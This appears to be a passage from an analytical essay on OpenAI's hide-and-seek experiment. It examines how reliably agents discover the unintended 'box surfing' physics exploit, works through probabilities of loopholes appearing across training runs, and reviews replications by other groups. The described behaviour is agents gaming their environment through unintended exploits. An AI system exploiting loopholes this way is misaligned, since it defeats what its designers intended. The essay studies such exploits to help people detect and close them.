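Baker compared the agents' progress to evolution in an interview with Quanta Magazine. When one side learns a skill, he said, "It's a beneficial mutation, and they keep it." That applies to skills the agents have already learned well, but they can much more easily lose what they did in a single lucky ride on a box.

PPO gives earlier actions less credit for a success. With OpenAI's settings, the credit is multiplied by 0.998 × 0.95, or about 0.948, for every step back. Suppose a seeker parks a box next to a ramp, climbs up, and sees a hider 50 steps after parking the box. Parking the box gets about 7 percent of the credit for that success, or half a percent if the gap is 100 steps. Training also uses each recorded stretch of play for at most four optimization steps and then discards it.

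Repeated rides have a much stronger effect. After enough of them, the value network begins to predict a better score as soon as a seeker is standing on a box, so climbing up earns credit before a hider comes into view. The predicted score then also rises when the box is parked beside the ramp, because that leads to the climb. The seekers learn the sequence backwards, the order that Chen and colleagues use on purpose for rock-paper-scissors. In ordinary self-play, this requires several accidental rides close enough together.

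OpenAI's researchers also found an ability that their agents did not keep. They saved networks from each of the six stages and tested them on tasks outside the game. In one task, an agent watches six boxes move left or right until they disappear behind walls, and much later has to predict how many went each way. The first-stage network did extremely well, far better than those from later stages. But hide-and-seek rewards seekers for getting into forts and doesn't directly reward counting hidden boxes. A skill that keeps winning games should be much less likely to be lost, so I would expect surfing to last once it is common, at least until the hiders learn to lock the boxes.

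### How much the researchers' surprise counts for

According to Quanta Magazine, the first four stages did not surprise the OpenAI team that built the game, but box surfing did. Surfing therefore can't have been an obvious consequence of the rules. The team's surprise is poor evidence of how often surfing happens, though, because a strategy can be hard to predict and still appear in every run.

In the food game, the hiders learned to wall in the frozen seekers. The researchers had expected them to build one large fort over as much of the food as possible, and called this behavior "completely surprising to us". Yet the hiders did much the same thing in all three versions of the game.

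Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the AI company Nnaisense, reacted differently, asking Quanta Magazine whether such results should surprise anyone after Dota and StarCraft, two video games in which AI teams had already invented new strategies. He and the OpenAI team can both be right, because it is reasonable to expect self-play to produce something its designers did not foresee, even if nobody can say in advance what it will be.

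OpenAI writes that agents "quite often" find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine. Suppose a game has four possible exploits, including box surfing, and each run has an independent 20 percent chance of finding each one. At least one exploit would then appear in 59 percent of runs, and the chance of seeing none in three runs would be only 7 percent. So it is much easier to defend the claim that some exploit was bound to appear than the claim that box surfing was.

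### The researchers' case for a robust sequence

OpenAI's researchers judge the whole sequence of strategies to be "fairly robust as long as we randomize the environment during training". Their judgment deserves weight because they watched the agents train and compared versions with more and less randomness. Randomization helped even though it gave the agents a wider range of situations to learn, which could easily have slowed them down.

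The published results include at least four surfing runs, which fits what the researchers say, unless they trained many runs of each version and reported only the best.

The order of the stages looks especially robust. Forts came first, then ramp use, then ramp defense in the quadrant game, the version with a fixed food area, and the small game that Chen and colleagues used. One would expect this order, because a seeker has no use for a ramp until there is a wall to climb. How far a run gets through the stages seems to vary much more.

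However, "fairly robust" leaves the rate unclear, since it could describe all runs of the default game reaching surfing or seven in ten doing so.

According to Packt Hub's copy of OpenAI's list, hiders learned to run away endlessly with a box "in rare cases", when nothing penalized them for leaving the play area. The entry on box surfing has no such qualifier, which may mean that surfing was common. This is weak evidence, because "rare cases" could refer to games instead of runs, and researchers would not normally report how often something happened in a short list of curiosities.

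### If only one run in three surfed

Hypothetically, if only one of the three plotted runs reached box surfing, that would prove that not every run does so within 500 million episodes. The familiar six-stage story would then describe the run that got furthest.

If only one of the three runs reached box surfing, that would not show that surfing was a fluke. All three runs had the same physics, so the seekers in the other two could also have ridden boxes, and might have done so with more training. It also would not show that a run has a one-in-three chance of reaching surfing, because one run in three is compatible with almost any probability.

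If p, the chance that a single run reaches box surfing, is exactly one third, the chance that none of ten independent runs reaches it is (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7 percent. The chance that at least one does is therefore 98 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of runs and for a rarer behavior.

| Number of runs | At least one surfs, if p is 1 in 3 | At least one surfs, if p is 1 in 10 |
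|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 10% |
| 3 | 70% | 27% |
| 10 | 98% | 65% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 96% |

Laboratories often train agents many times while they adjust a game, so box surfing can be nearly certain to appear in at least one run even if any single run would probably not produce it. People outside the laboratory will probably hear about the run where it appeared.

The calculation assumes that each run has the same chance, independent of the others. Suppose the outcome depends on a setting that all the runs share, such as the size of the arena. There is an even chance that the setting lets two runs in three discover surfing, and an even chance that it rules surfing out. The chance for a single run is still one third, but the chance that at least one of ten runs discovers surfing is now only about half, because all ten fail if the setting rules it out. Varying the settings between runs would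 reduce this risk, but repeating the same experiment would not.

### Why three clean runs prove little

The same arithmetic applies to checking a game for loopholes. If one run in three finds an exploit, three test runs will all miss it 30 percent of the time. If one run in ten finds it, that rises to 73 percent.

Suppose a team trains three agents in an environment where one run in ten finds an exploit. The team sees nothing wrong and trains 20 more. There is an 88 percent chance that at least one of the 20 finds the exploit. The chance that the first three all miss it and at least one of the next 20 finds it is 64 percent.

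Short test runs make this worse, because they can end before a late exploit appears. When a team knows about a loophole, closing it is more reliable than watching for it. For example, if players could push themselves only while touching the floor, seekers could not surf the way OpenAI's did, no matter how many runs there were.

### What other groups found

Reruns by other groups would be the best evidence of how often box surfing appears. Several groups have trained agents in some form of hide-and-seek. The four discussed here do not report box surfing, but none of them fairly tested whether it would appear.

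Mei and colleagues came closest to repeating the experiment, since they kept the original rules, network and PPO settings, but they followed the game only as far as ramp defense and did not publish the number of runs. Chen and colleagues, who included Yi Wu from the original project, measured how many samples their agents needed to reach the equilibrium. Their game has only one box, so their results can't show what happens when hiders leave spare boxes unused.

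Faster simulators could reduce the compute needed for full reruns. *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation* (Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) introduced Madrona, a framework for building training environments. Its batch simulation uses a single engine to advance many worlds at once. That would help with the hundreds of millions of games that come before box surfing, but training the networks would still take compute.

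Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) changed the game much more in *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*. They let the players fly and left out the ramps, because a flying seeker could go over a wall without one. They gave the hiders rooms with doors and windows to block with movable props, and trained the hiders through four levels of increasing difficulty.

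The players learned to run and chase, and the hiders learned to build forts. Kamal and colleagues also count seekers that fly up and in through a window as having learned "ramp use", a loose use of the term, since those seekers used no tool. The forts are not quite the same achievement as OpenAI's either, because hiders in this game earned a reward for closing a door or window, whereas OpenAI rewarded its hiders only for staying out of sight.

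Kamal and colleagues report that their hiders learned to build shelters after 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million steps for OpenAI's, but OpenAI's figure is 25 million episodes, or 6 billion steps. Even with that corrected, the comparison is hard to interpret because of the staged lessons, the extra reward and the different game.

They also trained hiders without the staged lessons. After 3.3 million steps, these hiders had learned only to run away. This is weak evidence that fort building is not bound to appear, because the training was so short. A game could last up to 3,072 steps, so the hiders had played the equivalent of only about a thousand full-length games, while OpenAI's hiders needed 25 million games to learn to build forts.

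From 5.3 million steps on, the seekers trained against hiders that could close off their rooms, and the seekers' reward fell steeply. But the experiment has almost no bearing on box surfing, because there were no ramps to climb and the seekers could fly, so they had no need to stand on a box.

*AgentGarten*, published in October 2026, also differs in that its pretrained players already know a great deal about objects and tools. One hider prepares the scene, and then one seeker takes over. Each player sees first-person images of the game, acts by writing short Python programs, and adds lessons to its playbook after each round.

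In the one recorded run, shelters appeared in round 4, within 20 games, and the ramp crossing in round 10, within 50 games. According to the technical report, this efficiency should not be compared directly with OpenAI's millions of episodes, because OpenAI's agents had to learn everything from scratch. The report does not report ramp defense, so the seekers had little reason to look for a substitute for the ramp.

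Pretraining could make box surfing easier or harder to discover. A model that has learned what ramps are for will quickly think of using one. But the same knowledge may make it less likely to try surfing, because anyone familiar with real boxes would expect that you can't move a box by pulling on it while standing on it, an expectation OpenAI's agents did not have. A model trained on text from the web may also have read about OpenAI's surfing seekers. If it then tried surfing, it would only be recalling what it had read, so the run could not count toward an estimate of how often agents discover surfing for themselves.
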